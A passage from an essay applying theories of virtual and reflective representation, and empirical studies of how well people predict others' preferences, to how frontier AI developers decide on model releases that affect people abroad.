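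Mansbridge acknowledges that choosing representatives by background has drawbacks. It encourages the idea that all members of a group think alike. It can also make voters less vigilant, and she cites research by Carol Swain, who concluded that more Black members of Congress would not necessarily mean more representation of Black people's tangible interests. The benefits vary too. One study found that Black constituents were more likely to contact a Black representative than a white one, but a similar study of women found no such difference. Mansbridge therefore answers the question in her title with a "contingent yes". She considered another group in *Should Workers Represent Workers?* (2015), and in *Contingent Yes Revisited* (2023) she wrote that the effort people put into descriptive representation should vary with the need for it.

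Frontier AI looks like a case of high need. Its effects are new, so many people have not yet worked out what they want from developers, and few political parties have a position on staged release. Having staff from all over the world helps a developer, since an engineer who grew up in Lagos may spot a problem her colleagues would miss. But Mansbridge explains why one such person is seldom enough. Members of a group disagree with one another, a lone member may be reluctant to voice an unpopular view, and one person cannot attend every meeting where an organisation makes decisions. The company also chose the engineer and pays her salary, and she may not have visited a Nigerian clinic in ten years.

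Developers also lack the incentive that leads Mansbridge's right-handed politician to vote in left-handers' interests, which is that left-handers can remove him from office. Affected non-users can't remove a developer's chief executive, so even their most obvious and best-known interests depend on whether the company's leaders share them or care about them.

### Testing a developer

These arguments suggest some conditions under which people abroad could reasonably rely on a developer's leaders:

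- The harm would also fall on the leaders, about as soon and about as badly.
- The leaders would not gain much more than other people from the choice that risks the harm.
- Some of the people affected have a real say, or could get one without first ceasing to be the people affected.
- The leaders know enough about those people's lives to notice the harm, and the people trust the company enough to report it.
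- The people's interests are clear enough for an outsider to describe them.

The case for virtual representation is strongest when the risk is human extinction. If a model killed everyone, the developer's leaders and their children would die too, and the leaders don't need a survey to know that people abroad want to live.

People deciding on a release might not choose as a stranger would, even if they face the same risk, because they may have more to gain. Suppose an executive would accept up to a 1 in 100 chance of death for the wealth and prestige of a successful release, while a farmer abroad, who expects little from it, would accept only up to 1 in 10,000. If the release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, the executive would go ahead and the farmer would not. The difference could also go the other way, since someone with a fatal illness that AI might help cure could reasonably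 accept more risk than a healthy executive.

The weak connection Dulany described is a problem here as well. The argument that one release could lead to a catastrophe is long and disputed, while the revenue arrives this quarter. People who share a remote danger may not feel it strongly enough to give up an immediate benefit.

Fraud in a language that no employee speaks is close to the worst case for virtual representation. Suppose criminals use a new model to imitate the voices of relatives and ask for money. If they do this in English, some of the calls will go to employees' parents, who will tell their children about them. If they do it in a language spoken by two million farmers, nobody at the company will get a call or be able to understand a recording of one. The company may even earn money from the criminals' subscriptions. The farmers' interest in keeping their savings is clear, so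 the company's leaders would know what to do if they learned of the fraud, but they have no particular reason to look for it.

Attacks on hospitals fall in between, and much depends on the software each hospital runs. A hospital in Lagos that runs the same system as one in San Francisco benefits when the developer helps repair it, even if no one considered Lagos. A clinic with obscure local software doesn't get that protection. So a developer could represent some patients in a city quite well and others in the same city badly.

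Job losses are harder to classify. Programmers at a frontier developer may expect AI to do their own work, just as a translator may. But programmers who own shares in the company, unlike the translator, may also get rich from the model that ends their careers. So even if both fear losing work, that fear is a poor guide to whether the programmers would delay a release.

People abroad would also struggle to meet the condition about getting a say. A nurse in Lagos could in principle move to California and join the company, just as a colonist could have moved to England to vote. She could more easily become a customer, but she would then have only a customer's influence. The interests at issue are the ones she has as a patient, or as a nurse at a hospital under attack.

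### A safeguard that insiders would reject

A release can leave some people worse off even when nobody wants to hurt anyone. Suppose it brings the developer's staff, investors and customers a net gain of 95 units. People abroad gain 10 units from better services but lose 40 to fraud, a net loss of 30. The two groups together still have a net gain of 65 units.

Now suppose the developer could add a safeguard that prevents 35 units of fraud abroad but reduces insiders' gains by 10 units through delay and engineering work. Insiders would then gain 85 and people abroad would gain 5, for a total of 90. The safeguard is clearly worth having, but insiders who count only themselves would reject it because they would gain 85 instead of 95.

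More generally, let c be what a safeguard costs insiders, b the harm it prevents among insiders, and B the harm it prevents among outsiders. Let w be the weight insiders give to a unit of harm to an outsider, where 1 means they care about it as much as a unit of harm to themselves and 0 means they don't care at all. Insiders will adopt the safeguard if

b + wB > c.

In the example, b is 0, B is 35 and c is 10, so insiders adopt the safeguard if w is more than 10/35, or about 0.29. They can therefore make the right choice even if they care about strangers slightly less than a third as much as about themselves.

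Dulany's protection for British non-voters depends on b. If the same fraud also hit employees' families, and the safeguard would spare them 11 units, insiders would adopt it even with w at zero. Burke's sympathy corresponds to w. Mill's objection concerns B, which insiders have to estimate. If they underestimated it and believed the safeguard would prevent only 5 units of fraud abroad, even perfectly impartial insiders, with w at 1, would reject the safeguard, just as perfectly selfish ones would, because 5 is less than 10.

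This is why even sincere goodwill at a developer does not fully protect people abroad. It also suggests that a company whose staff already care somewhat about strangers may do more good by finding out what happens to those strangers than by trying to care more.

### Whether AI experts share the public's outlook

Surveys offer a rough check on Burke's condition about shared feelings. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) compared the views of 5,410 US adults, surveyed in August 2024, with those of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, surveyed between August and October of that year. They weighted the adults' answers to match the population. They found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and left their answers unweighted because nobody has definitive figures on who AI experts are. The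 expert results therefore describe only the people who replied, most of whom presumably have no part in release decisions.

| Share who agree | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
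| AI will harm them personally | 43% | 15% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 55% | 57% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | about 60% | 56% |

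The two groups differ most in their hopes. The public may be misinformed on some points, but the answers about personal benefit could all be correct, because people who work on AI may well gain from it while many others lose. In that case the gap reflects a difference of interests, and educating the public would not close it. Dulany rejected virtual representation of the American colonies because of a similar difference of interests.

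The groups agree much more about information, bias, control and regulation. This supports treating experts as virtual representatives, at least on whether someone should restrain AI companies. It is weaker evidence about any particular release, because people who want more regulation can still disagree about whether and when to release a given model.

Experts may also see dangers that the people affected do not. McClain and colleagues found that 62% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. If the experts are right, a developer that asked drivers only how worried they were would underestimate what they had at stake.

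The experts who worked for companies, and who are probably closest to the people who make release decisions, trusted companies more than the academic experts did. Among experts at private companies, 39% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of those at universities. Company staff may know more about their employers' precautions, or they may find it harder to think badly of their employers.

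All of these figures are for the United States and are more than two years old, which is a long time in AI. They don't measure how far a developer's outlook is from that of people in Nigeria or Indonesia. The gap could be larger, because those people have even less in common with the developer's staff, or smaller, if they are more hopeful about AI than Americans are.

Hiring a more varied staff might bring developers' views closer to the public's. In the survey, three quarters of the experts thought that AI's designers did at least somewhat well at considering men's views, but only 44% said the same of women's views. Among female experts, 36% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 63% of male experts. An all-female group of experts would therefore have been 19 percentage points more optimistic than the public, about half the actual gap of 39 points.

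## Reflective representation: reasoning as the absent would

In reflective representation, decision-makers try to imagine what absent people would say and take it into account, even if they do not share those people's interests. Robert Goodin proposed a method for this in a 2000 article, *Democratic Deliberation Within*, and developed it in *Reflective Democracy* (2003). He had citizens and voters in mind, but a developer's staff could use the method too.

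### How the method works

Goodin builds the method on ordinary conversation. A person hears or reads about other people, imagines herself in their position, and asks what they would say about a proposal. She then weighs the answer along with her other reasons, and it may change her mind.

Suppose an executive plans to give a powerful hacking model to twenty banks six weeks before its general release. She reads about how rural clinics run their computers, then imagines a clinic manager hearing the plan. The manager would probably object that six weeks is useless to a clinic that doesn't know its software is faulty. The executive then needs a good answer or a better plan, such as offering to check the software that clinics use. If she feels sorry for the manager but goes ahead without either, she has empathised with him without deliberating.

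Ralston (2010), in *Dewey and Goodin on the Value of Monological Deliberation*, compares this with the philosopher John Dewey's account of moral thinking, which describes deliberation as "a dramatic rehearsal (in imagination)" of possible actions. Dewey pointed out that people can take back an act they have imagined but not one they have carried out. That is a good reason to rehearse the publication of a model's weights particularly carefully.

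Goodin thinks people need to do this reasoning in their heads because millions of them cannot have a discussion. A developer that listened to a million people for one minute each, eight hours a day, would need more than five and a half years. Ralston describes two alternatives, both of which Goodin rejects. One is to let a random sample discuss the question on everyone's behalf, but nothing guarantees that the whole population would have reached the same conclusion. The other is to let everybody talk informally and rely on elections to carry their opinions to the legislature, but Goodin complains that such schemes "guarantee everyone a voice but no one a hearing".

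Someone deliberating alone can consider several imagined people's views at once, whereas people in a conversation have to take turns. Drawing on Herbert Simon's research on attention, Goodin suggests that a person can hold about five extra perspectives in mind this way, which is very few compared with the number of groups a frontier model affects. The executive also has to learn about each group before she can imagine its views, and that takes just as long when the group is only imagined.

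According to Klosko (2005), in *Democracy and Liberty*, Goodin therefore wants the public to have more access to education, art and literature, and to a wider range of views. Art matters because it can convey what a situation is like for someone. A developer might learn from a table of fraud losses how much money farmers lost, but could learn from a farmer's own account why he believed the caller was his son.

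### A supplement to votes

Goodin offers imagined deliberation as a supplement to democratic institutions. He thinks it can achieve much of what public discussion does, but Klosko notes that it cannot produce a decision, so people still have to vote. *Sortition and the need for Internal Deliberation*, a draft paper about randomly chosen citizens, goes further, suggesting that talking is bad and imagining is good, though it calls its experimental findings tentative.

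The vote matters because it protects people whose perspectives others imagine badly. Affected non-users can't vote a developer's leaders out, so a company that adopted Goodin's method alone would leave out half of his theory. Goodin admits that even among voters the method depends on "unenforceable appeals to 'good will'". Klosko concludes that it does little more than tell citizens to think before they vote. That is a bit harsh, since "ask what the clinic manager would say" is more specific advice than "think", but he is right that nothing in the method makes anyone follow it.

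### The Queensland jury

In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) looked for evidence of internal deliberation in a citizens' jury. Such a jury is a small group of randomly chosen people who hear witnesses and then discuss a public question. This one considered the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough 30-kilometre road through rainforest in Far North Queensland, Australia. Environmental groups wanted to close it. Community groups among the 700 to 900 people living beyond its northern end wanted to keep it open because it connected them with the towns to the south.

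Twelve jurors met for four days, according to Niemeyer and Blamey's *Deliberation in the Wilderness* (2005). They visited the road on the first day, questioned witnesses on the next two, and spent the last day discussing the evidence and writing a report. Each juror also privately ranked five options, from paving the road to closing it. At the start, seven jurors ranked closure last and two ranked it first. By the end, seven ranked it first and nobody ranked it last.

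The jurors also completed a survey after the witnesses finished and before the final discussion. *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) reports that opinions changed far more before that discussion than during it. The information phase was three times as long as the discussion, but Goodin and Niemeyer do not think this explains the result, because opinions did not shift steadily or always in the same direction. They attribute much of the change to internal reflection. They also think the jurors took the evidence more seriously because they knew they would soon have to defend their views to one another.

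Thompson and colleagues found a similar pattern among 47 people on three Scottish juries about wind farms, which spent equal time on information and discussion. On a scale from −12 to 12, average support for wind power fell from 2.64 to −0.47 on the information day. It was −0.49 after a break of two or three weeks, and −1.30 after the discussion day. The result after the break fits poorly with Goodin's theory, because the average barely moved even though the jurors had plenty of time to reflect and 88% of them looked for more information. Some individual changes may have cancelled out, or the jurors may have done most of their reflecting while the witnesses spoke.

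Other evidence suggests that discussion matters more than the Queensland result implies. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2011 Irish experiment in which a control group that received the same information but did not discuss it changed its opinions less than the participants did. In Queensland and Scotland, jurors also questioned witnesses and talked among themselves during the information phases. *How Deliberation Happens*, which Niemeyer co-wrote, later endorsed the view that people are "poor monadic [solitary] reasoners but not poor group reasoners". The jury studies are therefore decent evidence that people do much of their thinking before a formal discussion, but weak evidence that they could do without one.

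They are weaker still as evidence about people who were absent. The Queensland jurors were supposed to visit the communities at the end of the road, but their bus ran late and turned back about 10 kilometres short. They got out in the rainforest instead. Niemeyer and Blamey think this accident made the jurors more aware of the forest's interests, and that meeting the isolated residents could have made them more aware of the residents' interests too.

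Two community groups also refused to testify because they distrusted the process. Local politicians spoke for the area, and a university lecturer presented the Indigenous perspective, although one juror belonged to an Indigenous community in the region. Another juror came away believing that locals used the road because it was relaxing, which he did not think was a good reason to keep it open, though the missing groups might have given him a better one.

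The jurors did care about the residents. Those who favoured closure wanted to phase it in over 10 to 15 years and improve other routes. But the surveys measured how far the jurors' opinions moved, not whether their picture of the residents was accurate. A developer's staff are in a similar position, since they spend months watching what a model can do but may never visit a clinic.

### Scanlon's test

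The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's work suggests asking instead whether absent people could reasonably reject a principle that permits the release. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Roughly, a person can reasonably reject a principle if it burdens her heavily and some alternative would not burden anyone else as much.

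Suppose a principle lets developers give large firms early access to a hacking model and do nothing for anyone else. A clinic's patients could object that this leaves them exposed to attacks that might shut the clinic down. An alternative principle would also require developers to check the software of small health providers. If this takes the developer a few weeks of engineering, the patients' objection to the first principle is stronger than the developer's objection to the alternative, so the first principle fails.

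Scanlon compares the objections of individuals, so one patient's death outweighs small conveniences to any number of users. But this makes job losses hard to judge. A translator may lose more from a release than any single customer gains, which seems to give her a strong objection even if the release helps a hundred million people a little. A defender of Scanlon's test could reply that a general rule against replacing anyone's work would deprive each person of many improvements over a lifetime. That is plausible, but it requires guessing what those improvements would be.

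Goodin asks what people would say, while Scanlon asks what they could justifiably say. The answers can differ, because a patient who has never heard of the model might have no opinion, and a bank might protest furiously at a trivial delay. Under Scanlon's test, the patient's interest in a working hospital counts even without an opinion, and the bank's anger adds no weight to its objection. The test also requires less knowledge of individuals, because it relies on reasons that anyone in the same position would have.

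But the test leaves the decision-maker to judge which objections are reasonable. An executive who badly wants to release a model could apply it sincerely and still favor release, because she may overestimate what would be lost by waiting and underestimate the harm to strangers.

### Objections to imagined dialogue

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas agrees that people should put themselves in one another's place, but he wants them all to do it together, in a real argument. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action*, he argues that each person has to take part because others may otherwise distort her interests. An executive who only imagines a nurse in Lagos may miss objections that a real nurse could raise, including that the executive is worrying about the wrong thing.

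Goodin answers that real conversation also depends on imagination, since listeners have to work out what a speaker means. This is true, but a speaker can correct a listener who gets it wrong. His better answer is that millions of people can't all talk to one another. This justifies imagining most of the people a release affects, but it hardly excuses a company that never speaks to any of them.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young doubts that people can put themselves in one another's place. In *Asymmetrical Reciprocity* (1997), she argues that their histories and social positions differ too much, so someone who tries may only project her own fears and wishes onto the other person. She cites Oregon's attempt to set priorities for public health care, in which many people without disabilities, when asked to imagine using a wheelchair, said they would rather be dead. Young thinks they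 were describing their own fears and did not understand the life of someone who uses a wheelchair.

Klosko cites the political scientist Ian Shapiro on another problem with the Oregon reform. The plan would affect only poor people under retirement age, who were underrepresented in the public deliberations about it. As a result, fewer participants could correct others' assumptions about the people affected.

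Young recommends that people start by admitting they do not understand someone else's position, then ask questions and listen. Goodin could reply that this is why he wants other people's accounts of their lives to inform the imagination. A good memoir by a wheelchair user might well have changed some answers in Oregon. Goodin's approach works only if such accounts exist and decision-makers come across them. An executive can find many more books about life in San Francisco than about running a clinic in rural Nigeria.

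Linda Alcoff argues in *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991) that a speaker's social position affects what her words mean to an audience, and that privileged people can reinforce the subordination of less powerful people by speaking for them. Suppose a company announced that its leaders had carefully considered the views of Nigerian nurses. The announcement could improve the company's reputation without giving any nurse more influence, and might make journalists less likely to call one.

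Alcoff accepts that people should sometimes speak for others, because silence can abandon those who need help. She asks speakers to examine why they want to speak, how their position affects what they say, and what effects their words have, and to remain accountable. Goodin's method is less open to her criticism if decision-makers use it privately to improve their own judgment than if they present their guesses as other people's opinions.

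The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises an objection that would apply even if the guesses were perfect. In *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, she argues that political decisions should be good and that the people who must comply with them should also be able to see that the reasons are good. If only the quality of decisions mattered, a small group of experts could rule whenever it decided better than the public. In *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, a reply to her critics, she objects to reforms that expect "blind deference" from citizens.

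Lafont writes about laws, and a model release does not order the nurse to do anything, so her argument doesn't show that the nurse must take part in the decision. But a person whom a release puts at risk also has a claim to a justification, and a developer that keeps its reasons private has not given her one. For ordinary politics, Goodin can reply to Lafont that his account keeps elections and public debate. A developer can't give that reply, though it could at least publish its reasons.

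### People who cannot be asked

Deciders can't talk to future people, so imagining their views doesn't replace a real conversation. Klosko notes that Goodin includes future people among the "mute" interests his method is meant to cover. Deciders may still project their own views onto them, and no one will be able to correct the mistake in time. Predictions about basic needs are safer to rely on than predictions about tastes. People in 2060 will almost certainly want food, health and the ability to undo their predecessors' mistakes, but it is much harder to guess whether they will want AI companions.

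In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large decisions change who meets whom and when they have children, and so who is born. A woman born in 2060 might not have existed if a developer had delayed a model in 2026. If her life is worth living, she can't complain that the release made her worse off, even if it was reckless. A developer that asks what she would say could therefore conclude that she would be grateful for the release.

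One way to avoid this is to compare how people in 2060 would fare under each option, whoever they turn out to be. This comparison doesn't help with human extinction, which would leave nobody to compare. The case for preventing extinction has to rest on the deaths of people who exist or on the value of humanity's future, not on complaints from people who will never be born.

In a Japanese experiment reported in *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues had small groups choose between an option that paid them more and one that left more money for later groups. In some groups, one member was assigned to negotiate for an imaginary future generation. In those groups, 60% of participants chose to leave more for later groups, compared with 28% in groups without such a negotiator.

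That is a large effect for a simple change, though the participants played for modest sums in a laboratory. The rules also fixed how much each choice would cost later groups, so the negotiators didn't have to work out what interest they were defending. The experiment therefore suggests that a designated negotiator can get insiders to give more weight to harm to outsiders, but it doesn't show that she would estimate that harm correctly.

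A trial in the Japanese town of Yahaba came closer to a real decision. Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues describe it in *Reconciling Intergenerational Conflicts with Imaginary Future Generations* (2019). Residents discussed plans for 2060, some as themselves and some in the role of people living in that year. The two kinds of group came up with different priorities, which suggests that the role affected their thinking, but no one can yet check which group better understood the residents of 2060.

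### What a company would have to do

A developer that takes reflective representation seriously could begin with a written case for each group a release affects. The case would set out what the group stands to gain or lose under every option the company is considering, including withholding the model, and the objections its members would probably make. It should also give the source of each claim and label guesses. For example, the claim that clinics in a region run software its maker no longer repairs might come from a survey or from an engineer's hunch, and the people making the decision need to know which.

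The deciders should read the cases early, before they settle on a date, because opinions in the juries changed most while people were taking in evidence. The cases should also include people's own words where possible, and material on groups that the staff find hard to picture. Otherwise the deciders may overlook some of the people affected, like the jurors who considered the forest but not the villages.

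Next, the company would need someone to argue each case in the meetings where leaders decide. The Japanese experiment suggests that such an advocate can change a group's choice, and Niemeyer's later work supports having the argument aloud. The advocate should be able to question the technical staff, and her pay shouldn't depend on the release date. One person could not represent everyone, because possible victims of an attack may want a delay while a clinic that needs to repair its software may want access immediately. An advocate for "the public" would have to drop one of their objections before the meeting began.

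The company should also keep a record of what changed. Each decider could write down a preferred option before reading the cases and again after the discussion, as the Queensland jurors did when they ranked options for their road. The record would list every objection, the answer to it, and any resulting change to the date, the safeguards or the choice of first users. The company might have to keep details of a model's dangerous abilities secret, but it could publish most of its reasoning about clinics or translators. Deciders who expected to defend their answers in public would have the same incentive to think carefully that Goodin and Niemeyer believe the jurors had. If the records of ten releases showed no changes, outsiders could reasonably suspect that the company had written the cases after making up its mind.

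## How accurately deciders predict what other people want

An advocate who argues a clinic's case in a release meeting can do harm if she is wrong about what its patients want. She may win a delay they would have refused, and the executives who agree to it will think they have respected the patients' wishes. Goodin's theory explains why deciders should imagine other people's views, but it doesn't show that they will do so accurately. Researchers can test their accuracy by asking one person to predict another's answers and comparing the predictions with the actual answers.

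### Imagining compared with asking

Most people expect that imagining themselves in another person's place will help them understand that person. Eyal, Steffel and Epley, in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), described a test of social understanding to 336 people online and asked whether people who tried to put themselves in the other person's place would score higher or lower than people who received no instructions. About 68% expected higher scores, and 16% expected lower ones.

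The three psychologists then ran 25 experiments and found no consistent sign that imagining another person's perspective helped. In one task, participants watched 20 videos of people smiling, each about four seconds long, and judged which smiles were genuine. Those told beforehand to imagine being the person in the video got 12.2 right on average, compared with 13.7 for the others. The imagining group did better in a second run, by 14.1 to 12.4, and slightly worse in a third. In another task, participants looked at photographs of the area around a person's eyes and chose which of four words described what the person was thinking or feeling. The imagining group scored a little lower all three times, but the differences were small enough to be chance.

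Imagining being someone else did reduce one kind of mistake, the tendency to expect others to act on information they don't have. Participants read about a girl called Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and goes out to play. Her sister moves the violin to a red container and then rearranges the containers. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container first. Those who had imagined being Vicki gave the red container a lower probability in all four experiments that used this task.

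Setting aside one's own view improves a prediction only if that view was misleading. Suppose an executive rates early access to a model at 9 out of 10 and assumes that a nurse in Lagos would too. She then reminds herself that the nurse may see things differently and lowers her guess to 6, without having learned anything about the nurse. If the nurse's real answer is 3, the executive's error falls from 6 points to 3, but if it is 9, her error rises from 0 to 3.

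Some of the experiments gave participants more information about the person they were judging. Couples predicted how much their partners liked 37 activities, such as bowling and doing the dishes, and strangers predicted each other's taste in films or art after a short conversation. Participants told to imagine the other person's perspective made slightly larger errors overall, although there was no reliable difference under two other scoring methods. Across all 25 experiments, imagining lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Because this effect is small and Eyal and colleagues could not explain it, the safer conclusion is that imagining did not help.

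The last experiment compared imagining another person's opinions with asking about them. In each of 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average, one partner predicted on a seven-point scale how strongly the other would agree or disagree with 20 statements. The statements came from a consumer opinion survey. In the earlier experiments that used this survey, they covered topics such as wanting to spend a year in London or Paris and how much force the police should use.

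The researchers randomly divided the predictors into five groups. One group could use any strategy. Another spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. The other three spent five minutes questioning their partners, one group about all the statements, one about the even-numbered ones and one about the odd-numbered ones. The partners answered in words, without using the scale, and each pair separated before the test began.

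| What predictors did first | Average error, in points on the scale | Exactly right, out of 20 | How many they thought they got exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

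The people who had asked about everything made about half the error of those who had imagined instead, which is unsurprising because they had already heard the answers. But the two groups were about equally confident, and predictors in every group greatly overestimated their accuracy. An executive who feels sure that she understands the clinic's patients therefore can't treat that feeling as evidence that she does.

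Asking about half the statements improved predictions only for that half. The survey's designers had chosen statements whose answers were largely unrelated, so people might learn more from a conversation about related questions. Still, a developer that asks nurses about AI in general may learn little about whether they want a particular hacking model to stay restricted for another six weeks.

*The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (2021) reports a partial replication with 160 pairs of friends, who met by video call. Predictors told to ask their friends about 21 statements were off by an average of 0.86 points, compared with 1.35 for those who could not ask. No one was told to imagine the friend's view, so the study supports the result about asking but does not test the result about imagining.

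Another 80 predictors were free to ask during a five-minute call. Thirty per cent asked about none of the statements, and only ten people asked about all of them. One predictor told a friend, "I don't want to know. I will answer it for you." The researchers had told half of the 80 that asking was the best strategy, but this did not reliably make them ask more. People who were more confident beforehand asked less, although they were no more accurate.

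Asking did not always help. In another experiment from the same article, students predicted how happy someone else would be with various divisions of money. The few who asked were no more accurate than the rest, probably because almost everybody likes getting more money, so the students could rely on their own reactions.

None of these experiments involved predictions about people in a distant country. The participants were mostly students, online workers, couples and friends, who had more in common with the people they were judging than a Californian executive has with a Nigerian nurse. That difference could make imagining the nurse's view more useful, because the executive's own view is a worse guide, or less useful, because she knows less about the nurse.

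The experiments also didn't test whether imagining other people's perspectives prompts deciders to consider those people at all. Every participant had to predict another person's views, even those given no special instructions, whereas an executive planning a release might never think about clinics. Eyal and colleagues say that perspective taking might lead a politician to consider what he already knows about citizens before proposing a policy, even if it doesn't make that knowledge more accurate. So a developer has good reason to have someone raise the clinic's case in a meeting, provided the clinic supplied the facts.

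Sharing someone's situation can help too. Eyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants guessed how another person felt about a series of images. They were much more accurate when they saw the images than when they watched the person's face. An engineer could learn about a clinic's situation in a similar way, by spending a week keeping its old computers running. But a short imitation can mislead, as when a sighted person walks around blindfolded to learn what lifelong blindness is like.

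### Relatives who decide for patients

Relatives who make medical decisions for unconscious patients have advantages that no executive has. They have often known the patient for decades, and most care a great deal about getting the decision right. Under substituted judgment, the usual legal standard in the United States, they are supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen.

David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of how well relatives and other surrogates predict patients' treatment wishes in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients imagined situations, such as being in a coma on a breathing machine with little hope of waking, and said whether they would want doctors to restart their heart if it stopped. The surrogates separately predicted the patients' answers and were right 68% of the time.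 Surrogates picked by the patients were no more accurate than those who were simply next of kin.

Even the 68% figure may overstate how well surrogates know what patients want, because some questions are easy to get right when most patients want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, surrogates predicted whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and were right in 96% of 200 cases. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who said "yes" every time would have been right 97.5% of the time.

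Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In the drug example, 97.5% of patients and the same share of surrogates said yes, so they would agree by chance in about 95.1% of cases. They agreed in 96.0%, so kappa is (0.960 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. On a harder question, about joining a clinical trial, kappa was slightly below zero.

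A developer could overestimate how well it predicts what other people want. If its staff correctly predict that people abroad want working hospitals and don't want to die in an epidemic, they have shown only that they know what nearly everyone wants. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* observes that doctors could simply give the best treatment if there were a clear one, so predictions of a patient's wishes matter when the choice depends on how that patient would weigh risks against benefits. Many release decisions also depend on how the people affected would weigh such tradeoffs, including whether to give defenders early access if some clinics would be left out.

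Shalowitz and colleagues found that earlier conversations about treatment did not make surrogates more accurate. The predictors in the experiment on couples had discussed the exact statements a few minutes before the test, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Earlier conversations can be less specific. For example, a patient who told his daughter that he didn't want to be a burden has not told her whether he would accept dialysis. The evidence is also mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review in which the median agreement was 71%, includes a study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. In another study, surrogates did better after hearing the patient discuss their values with a researcher.

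Couples also overestimate how well they know each other's wishes. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 667 people aged 50 or over in Switzerland. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes for the end of life rather well or very well, but the share who answered correctly ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. On 11 questions about what mattered to their partner, they chose the exact answer 5.1 times on average, though they correctly judged whether something was important or unimportant 8.6 times. People who were more confident that they knew their partner's wishes tended to be more accurate, unlike in the experiments on couples and friends.

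A rule based on surveys of strangers can predict a patient's wishes about as accurately as a relative can. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) used published surveys of Americans to write a simple rule. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios they could compare, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are higher than surrogates' overall 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest.

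This suggests that a developer can predict many people's preferences without knowing them personally, and that it may learn more from a good survey of Nigerian nurses than from the guesses of its one employee whose sister is a nurse in Lagos. But the rule required survey data from the population whose choices it predicted. It was also wrong about every patient who disagreed with the majority, and a developer that relied on averages would overlook minorities in the same way. Professional expertise does not replace survey data, since several studies found that doctors were even worse than relatives at predicting what patients wanted.

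### Politicians who estimate public opinion

A developer's leaders need to know what large groups want, which makes their task more like a politician's than a relative's. In *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2017) surveyed 3,765 American politicians in 2012 and 2014, asking them to estimate how many of their constituents supported various policies on nine issues. The politicians made large errors, even though they have a strong reason to get it right because voters can remove them. Those of both parties greatly overestimated support for the conservative positions, and Republicans accounted for much of the overall error.

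Politicians outside the United States also misjudge public opinion. In *Inaccurate Politicians*, Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues compared more than 10,000 estimates of public support by 866 politicians in four countries with the actual levels. The politicians made large errors, regularly misjudged what the majority wanted, and were hardly more accurate than ordinary citizens. They even misjudged their own parties' voters. Pilet and colleagues (2023) found the same conservative bias in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland.

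One partial explanation is that politicians hear more from some voters than from others. Affluent Americans tend to be more conservative and have more political influence, so a politician who judges opinion by the people she meets will get a distorted sample. Developers hear mostly from their customers, so they could similarly overestimate how many people want the next model soon.

Another explanation is that people in prominent positions assume the public agrees with them, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. In *Elites misperceive the public*, an interview published by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, a researcher says the effect was large and persistent in their data, even after the team accounted for where people got their news. The interviewer noted that this work gave less support to the idea of a general conservative bias. False consensus is probably the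 more relevant danger for a developer, since AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the American public is.

Warning deciders about this tendency has the same limits as telling people to imagine another person's view. When researchers encouraged officials not to project their own opinions onto voters, the officials became less likely to overestimate support for policies they favoured, but they got no better at identifying what the majority wanted.

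These studies tested politicians, so they only suggest that developers may make similar mistakes. A developer's task may be easier, because the politicians had to estimate exact levels of support for policies, while a developer may only need to know whether a group would strongly object to a release. But politicians have advantages that developers lack. They hold meetings with constituents, can read opinion polls and speak the same language as most of the people they represent. If they still misjudge what the majority wants, executives probably can't reliably predict what people want in countries they have never visited.

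### What poor households told GiveWell

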